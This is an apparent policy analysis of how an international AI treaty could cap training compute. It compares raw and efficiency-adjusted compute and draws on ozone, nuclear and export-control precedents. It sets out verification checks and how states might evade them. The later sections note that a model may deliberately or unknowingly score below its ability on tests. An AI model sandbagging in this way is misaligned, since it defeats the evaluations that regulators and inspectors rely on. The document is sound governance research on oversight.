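Changing the reference recipe can change the size of permits even if it doesn't change which finished models are legal. A forecast is more certain when a developer's recipe resembles the reference, because the two scaling curves are then closer to parallel. Suppose evaluators put A's multiplier between 20 and 40 and B's between 10 and 80. Both ranges have a midpoint of about 28 on a logarithmic scale, but if permits use the upper end, A gets 2.5 × 10^23 raw FLOP and B gets half as much. Each state would therefore want a reference close to its own recipes, preferably one that is already public so that the state reveals no secrets.

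A high score means a high multiplier and a small permit, so each government would want tests on which its own developers do badly. If B's models are strongest in B's language, B would gain from tests in A's language. By the *k* estimates above, a new mix of tests that lowered B's capability score by 0.1 units would multiply its permit by 1.6 to 2.3. Negotiators could limit this by fixing the subjects and languages before anyone measured the current models, though each side would already have a good idea of the results.

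### The incentive to understate

Each state knows its own multiplier better than its rival does. If permits depend on reported multipliers, each state gains by understating its own. Suppose both can understate theirs fivefold without being caught, so that A claims 2 instead of 10 and B claims 10 instead of 50.

| Who understates | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Lead | Margin left, in orders of magnitude |
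|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10^25 | 10^25 | none | 2.0 |
| Only A | 5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | A, fivefold | 1.3 |
| Only B | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | B, fivefold | 1.3 |
| Both | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | none | 1.3 |

If A is honest, B can gain a fivefold lead by understating, but this shrinks the shared margin by 0.7 orders of magnitude. If A understates, the margin has already shrunk, and B falls behind by a factor of five if it is honest. A state that values a fivefold lead above 0.7 orders of magnitude of margin will therefore understate regardless of what it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both states reason this way, neither gains a lead and both have a thinner margin.

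The outcome is better if both states fear the danger more than they want the lead. Each would then prefer to be honest as long as it believed the other was, and the treaty's main purpose would be to give each state that assurance. Scores from finished models could reveal a false claim, but only after someone had trained the illegal model, and only if the developer had not made it underperform.

B could prove its multiplier beforehand by giving inspectors its training recipe to run alongside the reference recipe, but A might learn the recipe as a result. If the treaty later collapsed and B could train with 10^26 raw FLOP and A with 14 times as much, A could use B's recipe to train with 14 times B's effective compute.

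| Recipe A uses after the collapse | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1.4 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.8-fold |
| B's | 7 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 | 14-fold |

B's recipe provides most of its protection against A's larger stock of chips. Disclosing it would also make secret runs more dangerous, because anyone who obtained the recipe would need fewer chips to reach the same capability.

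While the treaty holds, a leak does less harm under an effective cap than under a raw one. If A adopted B's recipe under a raw cap, its largest legal run would become five times as productive. An effective cap would cut A's permit to a fifth, so its best legal model would be no more capable than before. This advantage will matter little to a state that expects the treaty to fail.

Running a recipe also shows only how good that recipe is, so a laboratory could still have a better one in reserve. This matters a great deal for a common raw cap based on the best known recipe, because a state that reported a better recipe would lower the cap for itself as well as its rival. It matters less for a cap on each run, if inspectors can confirm that the developer uses the recipe it submitted.

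Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets its caps in raw FLOP, and they still list leaks of sensitive information through verification among its downsides. A treaty in effective compute could require inspectors to see more, because they would have to measure how well a training recipe works as well as count the operations it uses.

### Weights in the ozone treaty

Governments have agreed on weighted units before. The Montreal Protocol covers many chemicals that damage the ozone layer to different degrees, and gives each an ozone-depleting potential relative to CFC-11, an industrial gas with a weight of 1. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, the official text of the formula, a country's calculated production of a group of substances is

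sum of (quantity of each substance × its ozone-depleting potential).

CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80. Halon-1301, which is used in fire extinguishers, has a weight of 10.

The parties to the treaty fix the weights in its annexes and can revise them after scientific assessments. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, as long as that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

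The revisions can be small. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the weight of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 in 1995, a difference of about 0.07 orders of magnitude. In a dispute over whether a recipe's multiplier is 30 or 200, the difference is about 0.8 orders of magnitude, more than ten times as large.

Some of the ozone weights are nearly as uncertain as estimates of algorithmic progress. For HCFC-233, which covers several variants of one molecule, the annex gives a 33-fold range, from 0.007 to 0.23, and requires countries to use the highest value. But it gives single values for the substances it marks as most commercially viable. With AI, the most valuable recipes would be the hardest to assign weights to, because they are new and their owners keep them secret.

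The treaty also depends less on its weights than a compute cap would. It limited most countries to percentages of their own past production and consumption. From 1994, for example, industrialised countries could consume no more than 25% of their 1986 level of the main CFCs. A country that used only CFC-113 would have faced the same cut with a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8, because the weight applied to both its 1986 level and its new limit. Countries also total each group of chemicals separately, so they cannot offset extra halon with a cut in CFCs. The weights no longer matter once a limit reaches zero.

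An AI treaty could copy the percentage rule by limiting each state to some fraction of the effective compute of its own best model before the treaty. Many conversion errors would then cancel, but the rule would preserve the leader's advantage, so a state that is behind would be unlikely to sign.

### Carbon-dioxide equivalents

In 2016, the parties extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, which replaced many ozone-depleting gases but warm the climate. To count HFCs, countries multiply the quantity of each gas by its 100-year global warming potential relative to carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800.

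Physics cannot settle the choice of a 100-year period. Methane leaves the atmosphere much faster than carbon dioxide, so a tonne of it counts as roughly 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but less than 30 over 100. A country with large cattle herds or a gas industry has a reason to prefer the longer period, while one worried about warming in the next few decades might prefer the shorter. Choosing tests for effective compute raises a similar problem. Evaluators can measure how well a model writes software or answers biology questions, but governments have to decide how much each ability matters.

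Updating the conversion values is also a problem, because a new value can make a country's past efforts look better or worse. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 2016, counts a tonne of the refrigerant HFC-134a as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That value comes from a 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had published newer figures before the amendment was adopted. Countries can keep using 1,430 until they agree to change it, so they can all plan around the same number even if scientists prefer another.

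### The effective kilogram

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its standard agreement with states, IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, defines a unit called the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the formula is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

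where enrichment is the share of the isotopes uranium-233 and uranium-235. DOE's *Effective Kilogram*, a definition from the US Department of Energy, gives the example of 10 kg of uranium enriched to 3%, which comes to 0.009 effective kilograms. At 90% enrichment, the same 10 kg would be 8.1. Less enriched uranium and thorium have small fixed weights.

The number of effective kilograms at a site helps determine how closely the IAEA watches it. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year, and a state must give notice before it exports more than one effective kilogram. The IAEA and a state can agree to change the maximum inspection effort if the agency's board finds the change reasonable, but the weights used to calculate effective kilograms are part of the agreement's definitions.

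The IAEA also uses a second measure that implies quite different weights. The IAEA safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. In effective kilograms, these amounts are far from equal:

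| One significant quantity | Total weight | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 27.8 kg | 22.5 |
| Uranium enriched to 3% | 2,500 kg | 2.25 |

The two uranium entries differ tenfold. Inspectors can tolerate this because a poor weight mostly leads to some wasted effort or less frequent visits. The same error in a compute cap would use up an order of magnitude of the safety margin.

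The nuclear agreement also protects industrial secrets. If a production step involves commercially sensitive information, a state can ask inspectors to treat it as a separate accounting area and track the material entering and leaving it. A compute treaty might similarly let inspectors measure the operations used in a training run and test the resulting model. This would work for finished models, but a developer seeking permission for a large run would still have to reveal something about its recipe.

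### A formula that governments replaced

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its members long rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second. In December 2005, they agreed to replace this with "adjusted peak performance", and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the change into US rules the following April. The new formula is

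sum over processors of (peak speed × weight).

Speed is measured in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. An 800 MHz chip that completes one operation per cycle and has no vector unit has a speed of 0.0008, so its rating is 0.0008 × 0.3, or 0.00024.

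Anyone with a chip's specifications can do this calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security offers a guide that it wrote with a technical advisory committee, according to its *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. AMD (2026) publishes the ratings of its server processors. A manufacturer does not have to reveal how it designed the chip.

The formula is easy to calculate, but it no longer measures what matters for AI, because it gives no credit for operations below 64 bits and AI developers do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A processor that could not do 64-bit arithmetic would get a rating of zero, however useful it was for AI. Partly for this reason, governments and researchers have turned to other measures for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list one of these, total processing performance, alongside FLOP and FLOP/s.

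Wassenaar members have also repeatedly raised the limit as computers became faster. They agreed on one increase in December 2009, but the US president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. They agreed on another in 2015, and the report followed in June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Delays that are inconvenient when a limit is too strict for modern computers become dangerous when a limit is becoming too loose. If better recipes gave a tenfold gain each year, a delay as long as the first, 14 months, would use up about 1.2 orders of magnitude of a margin in raw FLOP.

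### Which conditions effective compute meets

States could agree on the older weights largely because those weights describe things that stay the same. The chemistry of CFC-11 does not change when a company finds a better way to make it, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample without knowing who produced it. A recipe's multiplier is not fixed in this way, because it depends on the reference, the tests and often the size of the run. Holding all of these constant would make the result repeatable, but the states would still have to agree on which reference, tests and run size to use.

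The treaties also apply their weights to closed lists. The ozone treaty has to add new substances one by one, but a company needs time to build factories and find customers for a new chemical, while an AI developer can change its training data or learning rate in an afternoon. The ozone treaty gives a warming potential of zero to any listed substance without a published value. A list of training techniques would need a high default because unlisted items are riskier for AI.

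Secrecy is the condition the states could most easily satisfy, at least in part. Anyone can train a model with a public recipe, so laboratories in both countries could measure the recipe's multiplier independently and compare results. They would still disagree about tests and extrapolation, but neither side would have to trust the other's numbers or reveal an unpublished method. A treaty could base its conversion on public recipes alone and add an allowance for secret ones.

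In the two-state example, suppose the best public recipe has a multiplier of 10 and the states allow for secret recipes that are five times better. The common raw cap is then 10^25/(10 × 5), or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the raw cap at the start of this section. B keeps its recipe secret and retains its fivefold lead. If B's true multiplier is 200 instead of 50, its effective compute reaches 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a margin of 1.4 orders of magnitude remains. The allowance protects the margin without requiring disclosure, but A loses the equal treatment that made effective compute attractive to it.

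This approach would also discourage publication. Releasing a better recipe would lower the cap for everyone, so a state that wanted larger training runs might tell its companies to stop publishing. The measured multiplier would then lag further behind the secret ones, and the states would need a larger allowance.

### Rough weights for a fixed term

The best argument for using effective compute despite these problems is that a treaty's weights do not have to be exact. Governments could fix a multiplier for a term, accept that it is somewhat wrong, and let a technical body propose a new one at the end. The margin exists partly to absorb such errors. If *m* is the margin at the start, *n* the smallest margin the states will accept, *g* the yearly gain from better recipes and *T* the length of the term in years, the agreed multiplier can be too low at the start by a factor of at most

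10^(*m* − *n*)/*g*^*T*.

The next table assumes that the states start with two orders of magnitude and insist on keeping one.

| Length of term | Largest acceptable error, 3-fold yearly gain | 10-fold yearly gain | 50-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 6 months | 5.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | no error | impossible |

Rough weights are workable if the term is short. At a tenfold yearly gain, a threefold error could be tolerable over a six-month term, but not a weight of 30 that should be 200. The ozone treaty's procedure would be too slow, because its two waiting periods take about a year, and the safety margin would shrink tenfold before a new weight took effect.

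A common multiplier would also make disagreements easier to settle. The states could borrow the ozone treaty's rule for substances whose effects are uncertain and use the higher figure when their laboratories disagree. If A's laboratory found a multiplier of 30 for the best public recipe and B's found 200, both states would have to use 200. Either state could exaggerate the multiplier, but doing so would tighten its own cap by the same factor as its rival's. If each state had its own multiplier, the same rule would give each a reason to exaggerate the other's.

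States could agree on the multiplier outside the treaty's main text. Scher and colleagues suggest that numerical thresholds might be handled this way, much as the IAEA and each country settled the details of nuclear inspections separately from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The voting rule for an AI treaty would need more thought. In the ozone treaty, a two-thirds majority can overrule a country. If the United States and China each have a veto, the AI treaty would need a strict default, such as a cap that keeps falling unless everyone agrees to stop the decrease.

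For example, the treaty could raise the multiplier automatically at the end of each term unless both states accepted the technical body's figure. The automatic increase would have to be larger than the body was likely to find, or a state that wanted a looser cap would reject the measurement. If the increase were set at the top of Ho's range, a 50-fold yearly gain, the multiplier would rise about sevenfold every six months. If the body then measured only a threefold rise, accepting its figure would let both states use more than twice as much compute as blocking it would.

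## Checking compliance

After agreeing on a conversion, each state still has to check whether its rival is keeping to the limit. To check a limit in raw FLOP, inspectors need to know where the AI chips are and what they have been used for. If the limit is in effective compute, inspectors also have to measure how much capability the developer got from each operation.

### What inspectors can learn about raw compute

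In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors first locate the chips, then set aside those that could not take part in a large training run, and check that the rest were used for permitted work. They assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade these checks.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory. Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings for only about 15% of them. Governments should be able to do better, since they can require companies to report their chips and can use intelligence agencies.

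Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 chips could finish a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in under nine hours, and a hidden cluster of 100 would take five weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail as dangerous models take less compute to train.

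At a registered site, inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and watch the exits. This gives them an upper limit on the site's compute:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds

At MIRI's assumed speed, 1,000 H100 chips can perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in a week. A strict inspector would use the chips' peak speed, which is higher. If the owner declares a training run of half that size, the inspectors have to find out what the other half of that capacity was used for. The owner keeps a log of every job, and the inspectors verify as much of it as they can. They then check whether the compute they couldn't verify would be enough for a violation.

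Even an honest owner's declared total does not always match the compute used. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The treaty has to specify which figure counts.

Inspectors can check the log partly by measuring the chips from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a method that compares the current a chip draws with recordings of its declared workloads. The method worked when the recordings covered every declared workload. When one was missing, the monitor could raise false alarms or stop raising alarms at all, although a single control run was enough to reveal the second failure. A laboratory that changed its software every week would have to keep making new recordings.

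A power meter alone cannot show that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the operator controls the workload, number formats and chip speed, while the meter measures only their combined effect on power draw. Inspectors can set a much tighter bound on hidden compute if they can also repeat some of the declared work.

The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors load one copy at a data centre that both states trust, repeat the training up to the next copy and compare the results. They cannot check a whole run by repeating it from a fresh start because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, two runs with different random starting points end with different parameters even if nobody has cheated.

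Inspectors can reproduce short stretches of training, apart from small numerical differences. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same computation can give different numbers on different hardware, or on the same hardware if the chip schedules the work differently. Inspectors therefore have to decide how close a match must be. *OVIG* (2026) proposes using experiments to set a tolerance for differences in the gradients, which determine how training changes the parameters.

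### Which checks are ready

Scher and Thiergart rated each mechanism's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to prepare. The table gives their figures for the checks most relevant to a compute cap.

| Check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | under 1 year |
| Log of training runs, kept by the operator | High | under 1 year |
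| Limits on communication between groups of chips | High | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | High | under 2 years |
| Comparing power and network readings with known workloads | High | under 2 years |
| Adding up verified chip use | Medium | under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of the training | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Sealed processors that monitor the chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

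States could start on the first four almost immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. The estimates are two years old, but later research has not made the harder checks routine. *OVIG* still describes cryptographic proofs of training as costly and difficult to use at scale, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says they need research and development.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is one of the easier checks, but it is less useful for a low cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with connections between groups that are too slow for large-scale training. By MIRI's figures, a single group of 128 H100 chips could complete a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in about four weeks. The slow connections would therefore stop a run of 10^26 FLOP but not the smaller runs that a treaty with a wide margin would need to control.

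Giving inspectors more access can make up for immature verification technology. If a state lets foreign inspectors read its training code, they do not need a sealed processor to monitor the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining on-chip and off-chip checks with checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. An employee might reveal a secret data centre that satellites would miss.

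### What effective compute adds

Inspectors can learn a good deal about a raw total by counting chips and hours. To check a multiplier, they also need to know the developer's recipe. The developer would have to disclose the code, settings and data, including the post-training data, which may be among the company's most valuable secrets.

A joint data centre could limit how much it reveals by reporting only whether the recipe matches the declaration. Alternatively, a sealed processor beside each AI chip could count FLOP and record hashes of the training data. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does.) The processor's enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system in which a developer sends a record of the run to a public website as training proceeds. The website verifies the run with little compute and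 looks up the data's hashes in a library of known text collections. This would work well for public text, but inspectors would learn little about a private dataset that matched nothing in the library. Nobody has yet shown that sealed processors or joint data centres could keep secrets from a determined state.

The inspectors also need the finished model and proof that the declared run produced it. Some chips have a protected mode that runs only approved code and can hash the model, so inspectors can compare the tested model with the trained one. Scher and Thiergart estimated that preparing this for treaty use would take one to four years. At the time, Nvidia's version for the H100 worked only on a single chip, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks.

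Good tests may require access to a model's parameters as well as its answers. Evaluators need to change the parameters if they fine-tune the models first to remove differences in test preparation. A neutral evaluator could fine-tune and test the models inside a secure data centre and release only the score. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the states could jointly build an AI system to do this, but both states would have to trust it.

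The reference curve is easier to check because the recipe can be public. Each state could train the reference models on its own chips and compare the scores without learning anything about the other's secret methods. The test questions would have to stay secret. The curve also has to reach the limit, but the public suite described earlier stops at about 10^22 FLOP. Governments can afford a reference run of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost around ten million dollars by MIRI's figure, but they would still have to extrapolate above that.

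The hardest requirement to meet is agreement that the tests drew out the model's full ability. A developer may deliberately make a model score below its ability, or a model may underperform without its developer's knowledge. Either would lower the estimate of effective compute. With the average *k* from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a score 0.39 units too low would make the estimate a tenth of the true value.

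Evaluators would need deep access to the model and its training history to rule this out, and even that might not be enough. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced AI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. Relying on such answers is reasonable when a company cooperates, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept the developer's own assurances.

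### An inspection from declaration to verdict

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP of effective compute and danger begins at 10^27, as in the earlier examples. A developer declares a run of 3 × 10^23 raw FLOP and claims a multiplier of 30. The effective compute would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just inside the limit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also require approval and monitoring for a run of this size.

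Before training, the developer deposits its code, settings and data at a joint site and publishes a hash of the files, so it cannot replace them later without being detected. The developer plans to use 1,000 H100 chips for three and a half days. Inspectors visit, count the chips and find the plan plausible. They would not notice a second, undeclared run on unregistered chips somewhere else.

Next, the inspectors check the multiplier by repeating the two pilot runs the developer submitted, of 3 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, at the joint site. This takes about 1% of the compute of the main run. They test the results against the reference models and get a multiplier of about 30. If the developer had invented its pilot results, the inspectors would have caught it at this step.

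They still cannot confirm that the multiplier will be 30 in the main run, because some recipes gain more as training runs get larger. In the table, the first recipe has a constant multiplier. The second recipe's multiplier grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. The third behaves like the first up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, after which its multiplier grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, about as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew.

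| Recipe | Multiplier at 3 × 10^20 FLOP | Multiplier at 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Multiplier in the main run | Effective compute of the main run | Margin left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 |
| Steady growth | 30 | 38 | 60 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 |
| Late growth | 30 | 30 | about 170 | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 |

The rise from 30 to 38 corresponds to only about 0.04 units of capability. If the tests can place a model only to within 0.1 units, the inspectors could easily mistake the second recipe for the first. Even perfect tests could not distinguish the third recipe from the first, because their pilot results are identical. Repeating the pilots shows that the developer reported them honestly, but gives no direct evidence about larger runs. A third pilot at 3 × 10^22 FLOP would expose this recipe, but not one whose advantage appeared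 only at even larger scales. The developer may not know about the growth either, so it could honestly make a false claim that passes the inspection.

During the main run, the developer saves 1,000 copies of the model. The inspectors randomly choose 50 of the stretches of training between copies and repeat them, which takes about 5% of the run's compute. If a tenth of the stretches differed from the declaration, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.5%. If only 1% differed, that chance would be about 60%.

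A discrepancy in 1% of a training run hardly matters for a cap on raw compute, but it could matter a great deal for a cap on effective compute, because post-training can add a lot of capability with very little compute. Inspectors should therefore rerun all of the post-training and only a sample of the rest.

The chips served customers for the other half of the week. If the inspectors verify 90% of that work, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP remains unexplained, so the run used at most 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That equals the raw cap from the earlier examples, so the developer would pass under that cap.

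Inspectors judge effective compute from the finished model's score. Suppose that score matches the reference recipe's at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, as the developer predicted. With the average *k*, an uncertainty of 0.1 units means the true effective compute could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit lies inside that range, so the inspectors cannot tell whether the model complies.

If the treaty uses the best estimate, the model passes and the safety margin may be slightly smaller than intended. If it uses the upper end of the range, an honest developer fails. To be safe under that rule, the developer would have had to plan a run of about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model had scored 0.39 units below its real ability, the inspectors would have seen the same score, but its true effective compute would be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the limit.

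### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The nearest real case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the outside group used Anthropic's internal data to study how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

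METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence that METR could publish was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios of 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so better recipes are the likely source.

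Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the project, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if only the efficiency multipliers speed up, they have to provide all of the additional growth. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

The next table shows what METR's range would mean for a treaty. It uses the illustrative baseline from Anthropic's policy, in which raw compute and efficiency each grew threefold a year, and assumes that raw compute kept growing at that rate. It also assumes that every one-point rise in the index corresponds to the same factor increase in effective compute.

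| Speed of progress compared with before | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to use up two orders of magnitude in raw FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 11-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.5 years |
| 1.4 times | 22-fold | 7.2-fold | 2.3 years |
| 1.9 times | 65-fold | 22-fold | 1.5 years |
| 2.9 times | 590-fold | 195-fold | 10 months |

From the published scores alone, a treaty body could not tell whether its margin would last ten months or three and a half years. METR also used unpublished evidence for its overall judgement, but still would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. A cap might slow the gains, but the starting rate would still be uncertain.

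Outsiders can see less of the evidence than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material could speed up its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included the estimates of algorithmic progress, which a treaty body would need most. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. A government that already suspected a rival of understating its multipliers would be unlikely to rely on it.

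Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Treaty inspectors would need a legal right to finish such a check. They would also need secure funding and access, since METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Inspectors who tested only released models would probably have underestimated it.

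METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same data but did not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic said in August that it was just below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

### How the errors compare

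The table lists the errors from the inspection example. For effective compute, it shows how they affect a permit the treaty body issues before training.

| Source of error | Raw FLOP | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained chip time at the site | 1.1-fold, or 2-fold if inspectors can verify none of the other work | The same |
| Multiplier grows after the pilot runs | None | 2-fold to 6-fold |
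| Test result off by 0.1 units | None | 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold |
| Model scores 0.39 units below its ability | None | 10-fold |
| Unregistered chips | Inspectors miss the whole run | Inspectors miss the whole run |

At the registered site, the error in raw compute cannot exceed a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude), because 1,000 chips running at the assumed speed could not have done more work in a week. Inspectors can reduce this error by verifying more of the log. There is no physical limit on the error in a multiplier. If the pilot models scored 0.39 units below their ability, the tests were off by another 0.1 units in the same direction, and the multiplier then grew sixfold, the combined error would be about a factor of 100, which is the whole safety margin.

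Testing the finished model removes the errors from growth in the multiplier and from unexplained chip time, since the score already reflects both. Errors in the test itself remain, including any underperformance by the model. Unregistered chips defeat both kinds of limit, so the states would have to build the chip register whichever unit they chose.
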